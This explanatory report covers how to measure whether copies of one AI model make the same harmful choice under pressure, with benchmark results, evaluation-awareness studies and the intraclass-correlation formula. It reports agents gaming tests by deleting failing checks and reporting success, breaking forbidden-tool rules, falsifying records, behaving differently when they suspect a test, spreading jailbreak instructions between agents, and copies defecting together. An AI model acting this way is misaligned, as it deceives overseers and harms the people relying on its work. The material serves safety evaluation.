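# Measuring how alike the decisions of AI agents are under the same pressure

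## Why a failure rate does not describe a fleet

A developer can run many copies of a trained AI model at once, each on a different task or for a different user. Each running copy is an *instance*, with its own context and its own random sampling. A *fleet* is all the instances whose actions a risk assessment must cover over the same period. Before deployment, evaluators test the model in *pressure scenarios*, which are situations that give it a reason to do something it should not do, such as a deadline, a threat or an impossible task. The *harmful choice* is the action that the evaluator has defined in advance as the wrong one. For example, a programming agent might have an hour to make a set of tests pass when one of the tests is broken and no correct program can pass it. The harmful choice would be to delete that test and report success. Evaluators usually report a failure rate, the share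 of runs in which the model made the harmful choice. This rate does not show whether a few instances or nearly all of them would make that choice under the same pressure.

Two models can each make the harmful choice in 10% of runs but distribute those choices differently across scenarios. The steady model has a 10% chance of making it in every scenario. The all-or-nothing model always makes it in one scenario out of ten and never in the rest. An evaluator who runs each model once on 200 scenarios, drawn at random from a large pool, will see about 20 harmful choices from either model. The evaluator cannot tell the models apart from this count, because each run of either model has an independent 10% chance of producing the harmful choice.

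Now suppose 1,000 instances face the same scenario. If they are copies of the steady model, about 100 of them act. That number varies by chance with a standard deviation of 9.5, so it will nearly always fall between 70 and 130. If they are copies of the all-or-nothing model, none of them act in nine scenarios out of ten, and all 1,000 act in one out of ten. The average over many scenarios is again 100, though no single scenario produces that number, and the standard deviation is 300.

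The models differ in how much one instance's choice reveals about another's. If one instance makes the harmful choice, the chance that the next instance in the same scenario also makes it is still 10% for the steady model but 100% for the all-or-nothing model. Correlation measures this dependence. It is 0 for the steady model and 1 for the all-or-nothing model, and real models probably fall somewhere in between. To estimate it, an evaluator has to run the same scenario more than once, which is not necessary for estimating the failure rate alone.

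If each harmful act does a fixed amount of damage and the damage simply adds up, two models with the same average number of harmful acts have the same expected loss. The difference between them matters when harm depends on how many instances act together. A team that can review 150 incidents a day can handle the steady model, but not the all-or-nothing model on a day when it produces 1,000 incidents. All-or-nothing failure can also make a check by a second instance useless. Suppose the second instance must approve each action, and approves a harmful one exactly when it would have made the same choice itself. Under the steady model, harmful actions then get through in 1% of cases instead of 10%, but under the all-or-nothing model they still get through in 10%.

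The all-or-nothing model is in one way easier to repair than the steady model, because its harmful choices are concentrated in particular scenarios that a developer may find and train against. Correlation of this kind also does damage only if many instances meet the same pressure. If 1,000 instances meet 1,000 unrelated scenarios, about 100 will make the harmful choice whichever model they run. But many events can put a whole fleet under the same pressure at once, such as an outage that hits every customer, a change to the instructions that all instances receive, or an announcement that the model will be retired.

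### Three reasons why instances choose alike

All instances of a model run on the same weights, the numbers set during training. Given the same text, the weights produce the same probabilities for what comes next, so two instances can choose differently only because of random sampling. When the model has a firm tendency, with a probability of the harmful choice close to 0 or 1, its instances will almost always agree, but when that probability is near one half, they will often disagree. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research group Gradient Institute, compares the shared weights to shared DNA and concludes that adding more agents does not catch a flaw that every agent has.

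Instances also tend to work under the same conditions. They may share the operator's standing instructions, the tools, the retrieved documents, and the event that causes the pressure. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) designs a voting scheme for language models that validate one another's work. If two validators share a model family, a prompt template, or a body of retrieved documents, the scheme treats the correlation between their failures as potentially high until data justify a lower figure. Shared conditions can also lead quite different models to make the same decision. If the instructions say that a missed deadline will cost lives, several unrelated models, and some people, might delete the broken test.

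The remaining reason is that instances can influence one another, so that one changes its decision because of what it sees others say or do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues on networks of up to one million agents that can read images. A single manipulated image set off instructions that override a model's safeguards, and these spread between agents through ordinary exchanges. The number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. Influence can also arise without an attacker. Gradient Institute reports that agents in training and testing at leading AI laboratories, each meant to work alone, found one another and began to cooperate without explicit instruction.

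Influence between instances can make a fleet of the steady model behave like a fleet of the all-or-nothing model, if the 100 instances that act lead the other 900 to act too. It can also spread refusals, when an instance sees that another has refused and does the same. A test that runs each instance in isolation will miss both effects.

The three causes of correlated decisions call for different remedies. If instances share dispositions, a developer can retrain the model or bring in a different one. If they share conditions, the developer can vary their instructions and sources. If they influence one another, the developer can close or monitor the channels through which they see one another. A high correlation could come from any of these causes, so an evaluator needs further experiments to tell which are present.

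### Where the concern comes from

Reliability engineers have long dealt with the same problem in machines. They install spare pumps or valves so that one failure does no harm, on the assumption that the spares will not fail together. In a *common-cause failure*, one defect, such as a faulty batch or a wrong maintenance procedure, disables a component and its spares at once. When the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, grades a deficient component at a power plant, analysts adjust both the failure probability of that component and the probability that its redundant counterparts will fail from the same cause. In the regulator's experience, the second adjustment often accounts for a substantial part of the risk. An evaluator who sees one harmful run must similarly decide how far to raise the estimate for the other 999 instances. The run should leave the estimate unchanged if the model is the steady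 one, but raise it to certainty if the model is the all-or-nothing one.

Byzantine fault tolerance, the classical computer science theory of how networked machines can reach agreement when some of them malfunction, requires at least 3f + 1 machines to withstand f faulty ones, so a network of 1,000 can withstand 333. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* calls the underlying assumption, that machines fail independently, unsafe for language models. Suppose each instance in the two-model example is one machine and a harmful choice counts as a fault. The steady model then produces about 100 faults every time, well under the limit, while the all-or-nothing model produces 1,000 in one scenario out of ten, about three times the limit.

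A related worry is called *algorithmic monoculture*. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that when many decision-makers rely on the same underlying model, their outcomes become alike, and errors that would have been limited to one of them become errors of the whole system. The paper applies this to software that AI models write, defend and test. If models from the same source do all three jobs, some defects will be hard to detect at every stage. Gradient Institute adds that the people in charge may mistake such a failure for success, because several agents have checked the work and all agree.

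The worry about deliberate wrongdoing by copies of one system comes separately from writing on *AI takeoff*, the period in which AI systems become powerful enough to transform the world. In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, Hubinger expected the systems of that period to be very similar. Training a system costs far more than running it, so its owner will run many copies instead of training a new system for each job. Most other organisations will buy access to the same system, and competitors will copy a method that has already worked. Later systems will inherit much of the character of earlier ones, because developers will build them from those systems or with their help. Hubinger inferred that the deployed systems would be *aligned* (would pursue what their developers intend) to about the same degree, either all of them or none. He also inferred that a limited and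 visible failure was unlikely to come first as a warning, because systems that hid their real aims could wait and then defect at the same moment.

One commenter on the post objected that similarity is not a single quantity, so one should always say in what respect systems are similar. The commenter expected systems to share their algorithms but differ in their *fine-tuning*, the additional training that adapts a model to a particular use, and thought alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning only directs a sufficiently general system to a task, without changing its aims. The commenter was also unconvinced about warnings, and expected less competent systems to give themselves away earlier. Both argued from what they expected of future systems, using GPT-3 as an example.

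Part of the objection doesn't apply to a fleet of exact copies, because the copies also share their fine-tuning. We still need to say in what respect they are similar, and this has implications that the exchange did not explore. Instances of the steady model are exact copies of one another, and so are instances of the all-or-nothing model, so identical weights are compatible with a correlation of either 0 or 1. Hubinger's simultaneous defection therefore also requires either that the situation largely determines the choice or that the copies manage to coordinate. Another reader asked whether running two copies that cannot communicate would help detect failures. It would with the steady model, because the second copy would act differently from a harmful first one nine times out of ten, but not with the all-or-nothing model, because the two copies would never differ.

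Hammond and colleagues combined these ideas in a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, under the heading of homogeneity and correlated failures. Like Hubinger, they start from cost. Only well-resourced developers can build the most advanced models, and they can spread the cost of training over millions of instances, so a small number of similar models will probably power a great many agents. Those agents then share biases, security holes and ways of failing. Overlapping training data may make this worse, and so may training models on text that other models wrote. Hammond and colleagues also note that new developers have recently produced cheaper models of comparable quality. That may give the world more kinds of model, but it doesn't help a fleet that runs only one. Their proposed remedies include using a mix of underlying models, releasing updates gradually, and actively monitoring for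 correlated behaviour, which requires a way to measure the correlation.

### What researchers have measured so far

Most published measurements concern errors on questions that have a right answer. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that models from different providers give identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict for that pair. A count of providers or model families may therefore overstate how diverse a group of models is. Gradient Institute cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. (On a question with three wrong options, two models guessing among them at random would agree a third of the time.) The correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models,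 and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also reports that errors become more correlated as models become more capable.

These findings make it plausible that decisions within a fleet are correlated, but they do not show how strongly. They compare different models, whereas a fleet may consist of copies of one model. Copies presumably agree more often than different models do, since only sampling and context can separate them, though a comparison between models does not show how much more often. The findings also concern wrong answers, which a model may give simply because it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. An agent may delete a failing test even when it knows it should not, and whether it does so can depend on the deadline, the wording of its instructions or sampling. There is no good reason to assume that agents agree on such decisions as often as models agree on wrong answers, or to guess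 whether they agree more or less.

Statistical methods for measuring correlation between yes-or-no outcomes are well established, but researchers have only recently applied them to harmful decisions by copies of one model. An assessor who needs the correlation for a particular fleet will usually have to measure it by running the fleet's model through the same scenarios repeatedly.

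## Setting up the test: the pressure, the decision and what is kept identical

Before running a scenario repeatedly, an evaluator must decide what pressure to apply, which act counts as the harmful choice, how much the runs have in common, and how randomly the model picks its words. Each of these decisions can raise or lower the measured correlation even when the model stays the same.

### The pressure and its strength

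*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) raises the pressure on an agent in steps. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or extending its own reach). In each one, the agent has a safe tool and a harmful tool. Its instructions state that either would complete the task, but they forbid the harmful one by name and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool then fails every time, with an error message attributing the failure to a background system. The agent can keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool.

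At level 0 the agent receives only the task. It then receives up to 12 messages, each more urgent than the last and from increasingly senior senders. Every run uses one of six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent itself, offers of more power, or weakening oversight. Under time pressure, for example, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. The agent has up to 12 turns at each level and can see the whole history. The run stops when the agent calls the harmful tool or after all 13 levels. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it called the harmful tool at any point, averaged over the four domains.

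| Model | No pressure (%) | Up to full pressure (%) | Up to full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name (%) | Mean level at which it used the harmful tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 | 1.8 |
| o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9 | 22.9 | 48.5 | 4.5 |
| o3-mini | 15.6 | 33.2 | 50.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 | 5.8 |
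| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9 | 55.4 | 61.9 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6 | 66.5 | 83.7 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 68.0 | 74.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8 | 75.2 | 80.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 | 1.1 |
| Average | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 | 2.5 |

The last column covers the runs in which the tool's name sounded harmful. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were free to use the harmful tool, the models answered no in more than 99% of cases, so ignorance of the rules does not explain these choices.

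The zero-pressure baseline shows how much a model misbehaves without pressure. In this baseline the agent has at most 12 turns with a broken tool, but with the full sequence of pressure messages it has up to 156, so some of the rise in misbehaviour may come from having more chances to misbehave. Much of the rise probably comes from the messages, since more than 90% of the harmful calls by GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B came immediately after one. A control with neutral reminders in place of the pressure messages would separate the two effects.

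The stopping rule also hides disagreement. If one instance gives in at level 1 and another at level 12, both count as having made the harmful choice, although they would have behaved differently at level 6, which may be the only level a deployed fleet ever faces. An evaluator who wants to measure the correlation should therefore record the level at which each instance gave in, or start separate runs at a fixed level.

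Sehwag and colleagues ran each model three times, and the scores had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points across runs. This doesn't show whether a model made the harmful choice in the same scenarios each time. It could do so in a third of the scenarios in every run, but in a different third each time. To measure correlation, the evaluator has to record the result of each scenario separately in every run.

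Tests of newer models suggest that pressure does not always have such a large effect. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, routine work such as sorting a mailbox or migrating a dataset. They independently varied whether the wording was urgent, whether an unauthorised action was available, and whether the agent could still see the rules that forbade it. Urgent wording raised the overall rate of unauthorised actions only from 14.5% to 17.7%. When the action was available and the agent could not see the rules, it raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%. One likely reason for the smaller effect is that the agents always had a permitted way to finish the task, whereas in PropensityBench the safe tool never worked.

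In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) applied pressure through performance targets. In one of their 40 scenarios, an agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but finds only 30, and it has the access needed to falsify the records of 25 others. Across 12 models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Each scenario had two versions, one that ordered the agent to reach the target and one that only stressed its importance. The order raised the rate from 27.5% to 45.0% for gpt-oss-120b, but GPT-5.5 had a lower rate with the order (17.5%) than without it (25.0%). The difference for GPT-5.5 could be chance, since each version had 40 runs, but an evaluator should check that a version meant to apply more pressure produces more harmful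 choices.

Pressure can also come from the work itself. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that longer tasks and unreliable tools were enough to make agents break more of their constraints. In *Agentic Pressure* (2026), a rule forbids the agent from booking air travel, but its task is to get a traveller somewhere urgently. The right choice is a justified refusal, as it is for the programming agent with a broken test.

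For a fleet, the most useful pressures to test are those that could reach many instances at once. The evaluator should test each pressure at several strengths, include a condition with no pressure, and avoid relying on a strength that produces no harmful choices. Claude Opus 4.7 made no harmful choices in 80 runs, which suggests a low failure rate but gives no information about whether its instances would tend to make harmful choices together.

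Evaluators should keep results from different pressure strengths separate. Suppose a model makes the harmful choice in 4.7% of runs without pressure and 46.1% under full pressure, as GPT-4o did, and the scenario makes no further difference. At either strength, knowing one instance's choice doesn't help predict another's. If the evaluator pools equal numbers of runs from both, the overall rate of harmful choices is 25%, but once one instance has made the harmful choice, the chance that another in the same condition also makes it is 42%. That correlation is real for a fleet in which pressure rises and falls for all instances together, but misleading for one that is always under full pressure.

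### The decision and how to code it

The evaluator should define the harmful choice in writing before the first run. Anyone who has already seen the results can draw the line in a way that makes the instances look more alike, or less. For the programming agent with the broken test, a coding scheme might be:

- Harmful choice: the agent deletes the test and reports success.
- Partial act: it weakens the test, or deletes it and admits having done so.
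- Refusal: it reports that no correct program can pass, and stops.
- Request for help: it asks the user what to do.
- Unfinished: it runs out of time without doing any of these.

Ying and colleagues counted successful completion, reporting an obstacle and asking the operator to step in as one safe outcome. This is reasonable for a failure rate, but a fleet evaluation should separate them because 1,000 simultaneous requests for help could overwhelm the people who answer them. PropensityBench counts giving up separately. GPT-4o gave up at 52.1% of pressure levels and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 5.2%. Giving up did not stop the next message from arriving, so an agent could give up at level 4 and use the harmful tool at level 5. The evaluator needs to record the order of these actions and decide in advance whether the first or the last one counts.

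The way researchers code partial acts can greatly change the measured agreement. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, describes a request for copyrighted content that drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers in 20 attempts. If partial answers count as harmful, two attempts picked at random agree 81% of the time. Agreement falls to 52% if they count as harmless and to 41% if they form their own category.

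The definition of failure can also change a comparison between models. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, repeatedly gave small models prompts about safety and security. When Broadwater counted only harmful responses as failures, Gemma 3N failed about four times as often as GPT-OSS 20B. The ratio rose to eleven when he also counted failures to refuse, and fell to two and a half when he then added incoherent text. An evaluator who keeps the original codes for the responses can recompute the result under each definition.

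Where possible, each decision should be coded from what the agent did, without interpretation. Ying and colleagues read the outcome from the final state of a simulated system, and a separate language model, which could not see that result, agreed in all 250 runs of their main test across new tasks. Some decisions need a judge because intent matters. Li and colleagues had four models score each run for severity from 0 to 5, with 3 or more meaning a deliberate violation. In 96.5% of cases, at least three of the four agreed on whether a run was a deliberate violation. Larsen's two judges, also language models, agreed on 89.0% of responses according to the body of the paper (the abstract gives 91.7%). They differed most often over whether a response was a refusal or a partial answer. Random mistakes by a judge make instances look less alike than they are, but a judge that misreads a scenario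 the same way every time makes them look more alike.

### What "identical" means

The instances in a test can share everything except their random sampling, or they can share much less. The choice depends on which fleet the test is meant to represent.

| Design | What the runs share | What varies | Fleet it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats | Every word the model receives, including instructions, history and tool results | Random sampling | Copies started from one template on the same job, or one request sent many times |
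| Reworded scenario | The facts, the rules and the available actions | Wording, names and layout as well | Copies that serve different customers during the same outage |
| Same pressure, different tasks | The kind of pressure | The task and tools as well | Copies that do unrelated work when the developer announces the model's retirement |

Suppose the programming agent always deletes the broken test when the message reads "this must ship today", and never when it reads "please finish by tonight". In exact repeats, the instances always agree, and the correlation is 1. If half the customers use each phrase at random, two instances that serve different customers agree only half the time, and the correlation is 0. As long as the evaluator draws wordings and tasks at random from the same pool, the true correlation cannot rise as the runs share less. Exact repeats therefore give an upper limit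 on the correlation in a more varied fleet, and this limit may be far above the actual value.

Small differences in text can change the results considerably. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the tool still did the same thing and the warning about it remained. A test that uses only one name for each tool would miss how much behaviour might vary across a fleet whose operators name their tools differently.

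Results also differ a great deal between tasks. Ying and colleagues tested their five models on ten further tasks with the same urgency and the same missing rules, running each model five times per task. All 25 runs ended in an unauthorised action when the task was to restore an earlier version of a production system, but only 5 of 25 did when it was to grant access rights, and those 5 came from just two of the models. The kind of pressure alone therefore doesn't determine the decision, and a correlation measured within one of these tasks would not describe a fleet of agents working across all ten.

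In long tasks, even runs with the same starting text soon have different histories. Agent software often replaces old parts of the history with a summary when the text becomes too long. On four tasks, Ying and colleagues found that the rate of unauthorised actions was 0% when the summary kept the rules and 87% when it left them out. Two instances whose summaries differ in this way are no longer in the same situation. If a fleet shares a faulty summarising step, all its instances could lose the same rule, and many could then act together.

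To deal with diverging histories, an evaluator can save the full history just before the decision and sample many continuations from it, which shows how firmly that history determines the choice. The evaluator can also start every run from the beginning, which is closer to what a fleet does. In both cases, the test environment should not add unrecorded differences. PropensityBench picks one of five error messages at random whenever the safe tool fails, so two runs of the same scenario can diverge for reasons unrelated to the model. The environment that Ying and colleagues built always gives the same response to the same action in the same state. In all of these designs each instance runs alone, and tests in which agents can see one another need a separate set-up.

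### Temperature and seeds

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Lowering the *temperature* setting makes the model choose the most likely ones more often. At temperature 1 it samples according to the original probabilities, and at temperature 0 it always chooses the most likely option. Two copies given the same text at temperature 0 should therefore write the same thing, so an evaluator who repeats an identical test at that setting will find almost perfect agreement whatever the model's underlying tendencies.

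Temperature 0 also distorts the failure rate. If the decision came down to a single word, the steady model, with a 10% chance of choosing the harmful word, would never choose it at temperature 0, while a model with a 60% chance always would. Li and colleagues ran every agent at temperature 0, once per version of each scenario, to get its most probable response and make the results easier to reproduce. This suits a comparison between models, but it cannot distinguish a scenario in which just over half the instances would make the harmful choice from one in which all of them would.

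A *seed* is the number that starts the model's random number generator. Reusing a seed repeats the same random draws, which also makes copies agree by construction. Each run therefore needs its own seed, and it should use the same temperature as the fleet.

Larsen measured how much temperature and random seed matter for refusals. He gave 876 harmful requests to four small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five seeds at each. A language model classified each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one kind of response. Among responses at the same temperature, the share was 9.5% at temperature 0 and 19.6% at temperature 1. The average share of responses in a request's most common category fell from 95.1% to 89.6%.

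Responses varied even at temperature 0. Larsen suggests that tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors could be the cause, since they can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. So temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical behaviour, but the remaining disagreement comes from the hardware and not from the model's own probabilities. Larsen also calculated that a single response matched the most common category for its request 92.4% of the time, and recommends at least three samples per request. Three are enough to find the usual response in most cases, but the number of runs needed to estimate a correlation depends on the precision required.

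The 18% to 28% figure combines results from four temperatures. A fleet normally runs at one, so the figures for a single temperature are more relevant. The study also tested chat models on harmful requests. It shows that copies of a small model can disagree about whether to refuse, but it doesn't measure how often larger agents would disagree about breaking a rule to meet a deadline.

Broadwater gave four models the same 90 prompts, 100 times each at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Every model got through fewer prompts without a failure in these repeated runs than in a conventional test with three runs. Temperature had little effect on three of the models, but GPT-OSS 20B failed about 8% of the time at temperature 0 and about 3% at 0.8. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the lowest temperature will produce either the fewest or the most failures.

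Broadwater ran each of many prompts many times, which provides the data needed to measure a correlation, though he used it to estimate failure rates. He treats each run as an independent trial and multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of incidents. He warns that shared conditions in the serving system could make runs depend on one another. But even if the runs of each prompt are independent, some prompts may fail much more often than others. Incidents would then occur in clusters, which the expected number does not show.

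### When the agent recognises the test

A correlation measured in a test applies to deployment only if the instances behave the same way in both. Models can often detect that they are being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Instances given the same text are likely to detect the same clues, such as an implausible company name or a tool that fails too conveniently, and may then all behave well.

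Suppose that in deployment every instance has a 50% chance of making the harmful choice in every scenario, independently of the others. In the test, half the scenarios look artificial. All instances recognise those and behave well, and in the rest they act as they would in deployment. The evaluator finds a failure rate of 25%, but once one instance has made the harmful choice, the chance that the next one does too is 50%. The artificial scenarios make the instances seem correlated, although they would act independently in deployment. A test can also make instances seem less alike than they are. If only some recognise a scenario as artificial, they may behave differently from the others, although all would have chosen alike in deployment. And if every instance recognises every scenario and behaves well, the evaluator sees no harmful choices and cannot estimate the correlation.

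Recent models are good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of six open-weight models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

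These results show that models can recognise tests, but not that recognition changes their choices. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on 37 open models, argues that a safety claim should specify which aspect of awareness was measured. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested the effect on behaviour directly, in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. If the result holds up, one shared sentence can change the behaviour of many instances of the newer model, and a correlation measured on one version may not apply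 to the next.

Recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those where they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. Instances of one model could therefore disagree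 in a test because they guess differently about its purpose, which would rarely happen in real work. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that the test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

Anthropic's audits look for signs that a model recognises a test, both in its internal signals and in what it writes. According to results quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, internal signals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks models may recognise tests more consistently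 than researchers believe.

Telling a model that the situation is real does not stop it from suspecting a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions described a real deployment still put the probability of being in a test at 15% to 55%. More realistic scenarios help, but according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Inconsistent tool responses can reveal even a simulation built from real conversations.

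An evaluator can at least estimate how serious the problem is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in deployment traffic, and treats a higher rate in the evaluations as a sign that they look contrived. It also cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so discarding the runs in which the model voices suspicion is not enough. The evaluator can check more directly by running the same scenarios with and without a line that reveals the test, as peralice did, and computing the correlation for each version. If the two correlations clearly differ, the correlation depends on what the instances believe about their situation, and the evaluator has no good basis for applying either one to the deployed fleet.

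## Computing the correlation of yes-or-no decisions

Suppose 1,000 instances receive identical text, each samples its words independently, and the model has a 90% chance of making the harmful choice in this scenario. About 900 instances will make that choice, but their choices are uncorrelated, because someone who already knows the probability is 90% learns nothing more about one instance by looking at another. Correlation appears only when the scenario varies. One instance's choice is then evidence about the scenario, and so about what the other instances will do. An evaluator therefore can't compute the correlation from a single scenario, however many times they run it.

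### Deriving the correlation

Let pₛ be the probability that an instance makes the harmful choice in scenario s. The harmful-choice rate p is the average of pₛ over the pool of scenarios the evaluator draws from. A harmful choice counts as 1 and any other choice as 0.

Two instances in scenario s sample independently, so both make the harmful choice with probability pₛ². Over the whole pool, the probability that both make it is the average of pₛ². If the two choices had nothing to do with each other, that probability would be p². The difference between the two is the covariance of the choices, and the average of pₛ² minus p² is also the definition of the variance of pₛ. Dividing a covariance by the variance of a single choice gives a correlation, and any yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p). The intraclass correlation is therefore:

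ρ = Var(pₛ) / [p(1 − p)]

For the steady model, pₛ is 0.1 in every scenario, so its variance is 0 and ρ is 0. For the all-or-nothing model, pₛ is 1 in a tenth of the scenarios and 0 in the rest. Its variance is 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09, which equals p(1 − p), so ρ is 1.

Epidemiologists use the same quantity to describe how strongly a disease clusters in households or villages. Bottomley, Kirby and colleagues (2016), in *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?*, define it as the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. If the observations are independent once the cluster is known, it equals the variance of the cluster averages divided by the total variance, as in the formula above.

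The correlation also has a plain reading. The probability that both instances make the harmful choice is p² + ρp(1 − p). Dividing by p gives the probability that the second instance acts, given that the first one did:

P(second acts | first acts) = p + ρ(1 − p)

So if one instance acts harmfully, the estimate for the next instance in the same scenario should rise from p by a fraction ρ of the distance to 100%. If p is 1% and ρ is 0.5, one harmful run raises the estimate to 50.5%. If the first instance refrains, the estimate for the second falls to p(1 − ρ), or 0.5%. In the earlier example that pooled GPT-4o's runs with and without pressure, one harmful choice raised the chance of another from 25% to 42%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.23.

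### The correlation depends on the pool of scenarios

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of making the harmful choice in a tenth of scenarios and never makes it in the rest. Its harmful-choice rate, p, is 9% and its correlation, ρ, is 0.89. If an evaluator saved money by dropping every scenario that produced no harmful choices in a pilot, the same model would have a p of 90% and a ρ of 0. Both results are correct for the pool of scenarios used. Harmful choices can still be common when ρ is 0. In the second pool, about 900 of 1,000 instances would make the harmful choice. Evaluators should therefore report ρ together with p and a description of the pool.

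*How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* covers medical trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. For yes-or-no outcomes, it recommends estimating the correlation separately for each arm of the trial, because the correlation depends on how common the outcome is. In a test of agents, each strength of pressure corresponds to an arm.

The evaluator also has to decide which runs count as the same scenario. As with the reworded scenarios described earlier, grouping different wordings of one story together can lower the true correlation but not raise it. In Bottomley and colleagues' data on 428 children, the correlation for malaria infection was 0.47 within households and 0.28 within villages, the broader grouping.

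### Estimating it from repeated runs

The evaluator never sees pₛ itself, only how many runs of each scenario were harmful. These counts vary by chance even if pₛ is the same everywhere, so an estimate of ρ has to subtract the variation that chance produces. The usual method comes from *analysis of variance*, which splits the variation in a set of results into a part between groups and a part within them. Take S scenarios with T runs each. Let fₛ be the share of harmful runs in scenario s, and f the share over all runs. The method needs two quantities:

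- The mean square between scenarios, MSB = T × Σ(fₛ − f)² / (S − 1), measures how far the scenarios' shares lie from the overall share.
- The mean square within scenarios, MSW = T × Σfₛ(1 − fₛ) / [S(T − 1)], measures how much runs of the same scenario differ from one another.

Both sums run over all the scenarios. On average, MSW equals the variance of a choice within a scenario. MSB equals that same variance plus T times the variance of pₛ. Subtracting MSW from MSB and dividing by T therefore leaves an estimate of Var(pₛ), and adding MSW to that estimate gives the total variance. Their ratio simplifies to:

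estimate of ρ = (MSB − MSW) / [MSB + (T − 1) × MSW]

*Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* notes that this estimator tends to underestimate the correlation, though the bias is small when the correlation is high. According to *Neighborhood clustering of non-communicable diseases*, it performs well for both yes-or-no outcomes and continuous measurements.

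Here is the calculation for two models, each run ten times in ten scenarios.

| | Clustered model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs in each scenario | 10, 9, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 3, 1, 2, 2, 1, 3, 2, 2, 2 |
| Harmful-choice rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Σ(fₛ − f)² | 1.42 | 0.04 |
| Σfₛ(1 − fₛ) | 0.18 | 1.56 |
| MSB | 1.578 | 0.044 |
| MSW | 0.020 | 0.173 |
| Estimate of ρ | 0.89 | −0.08 |

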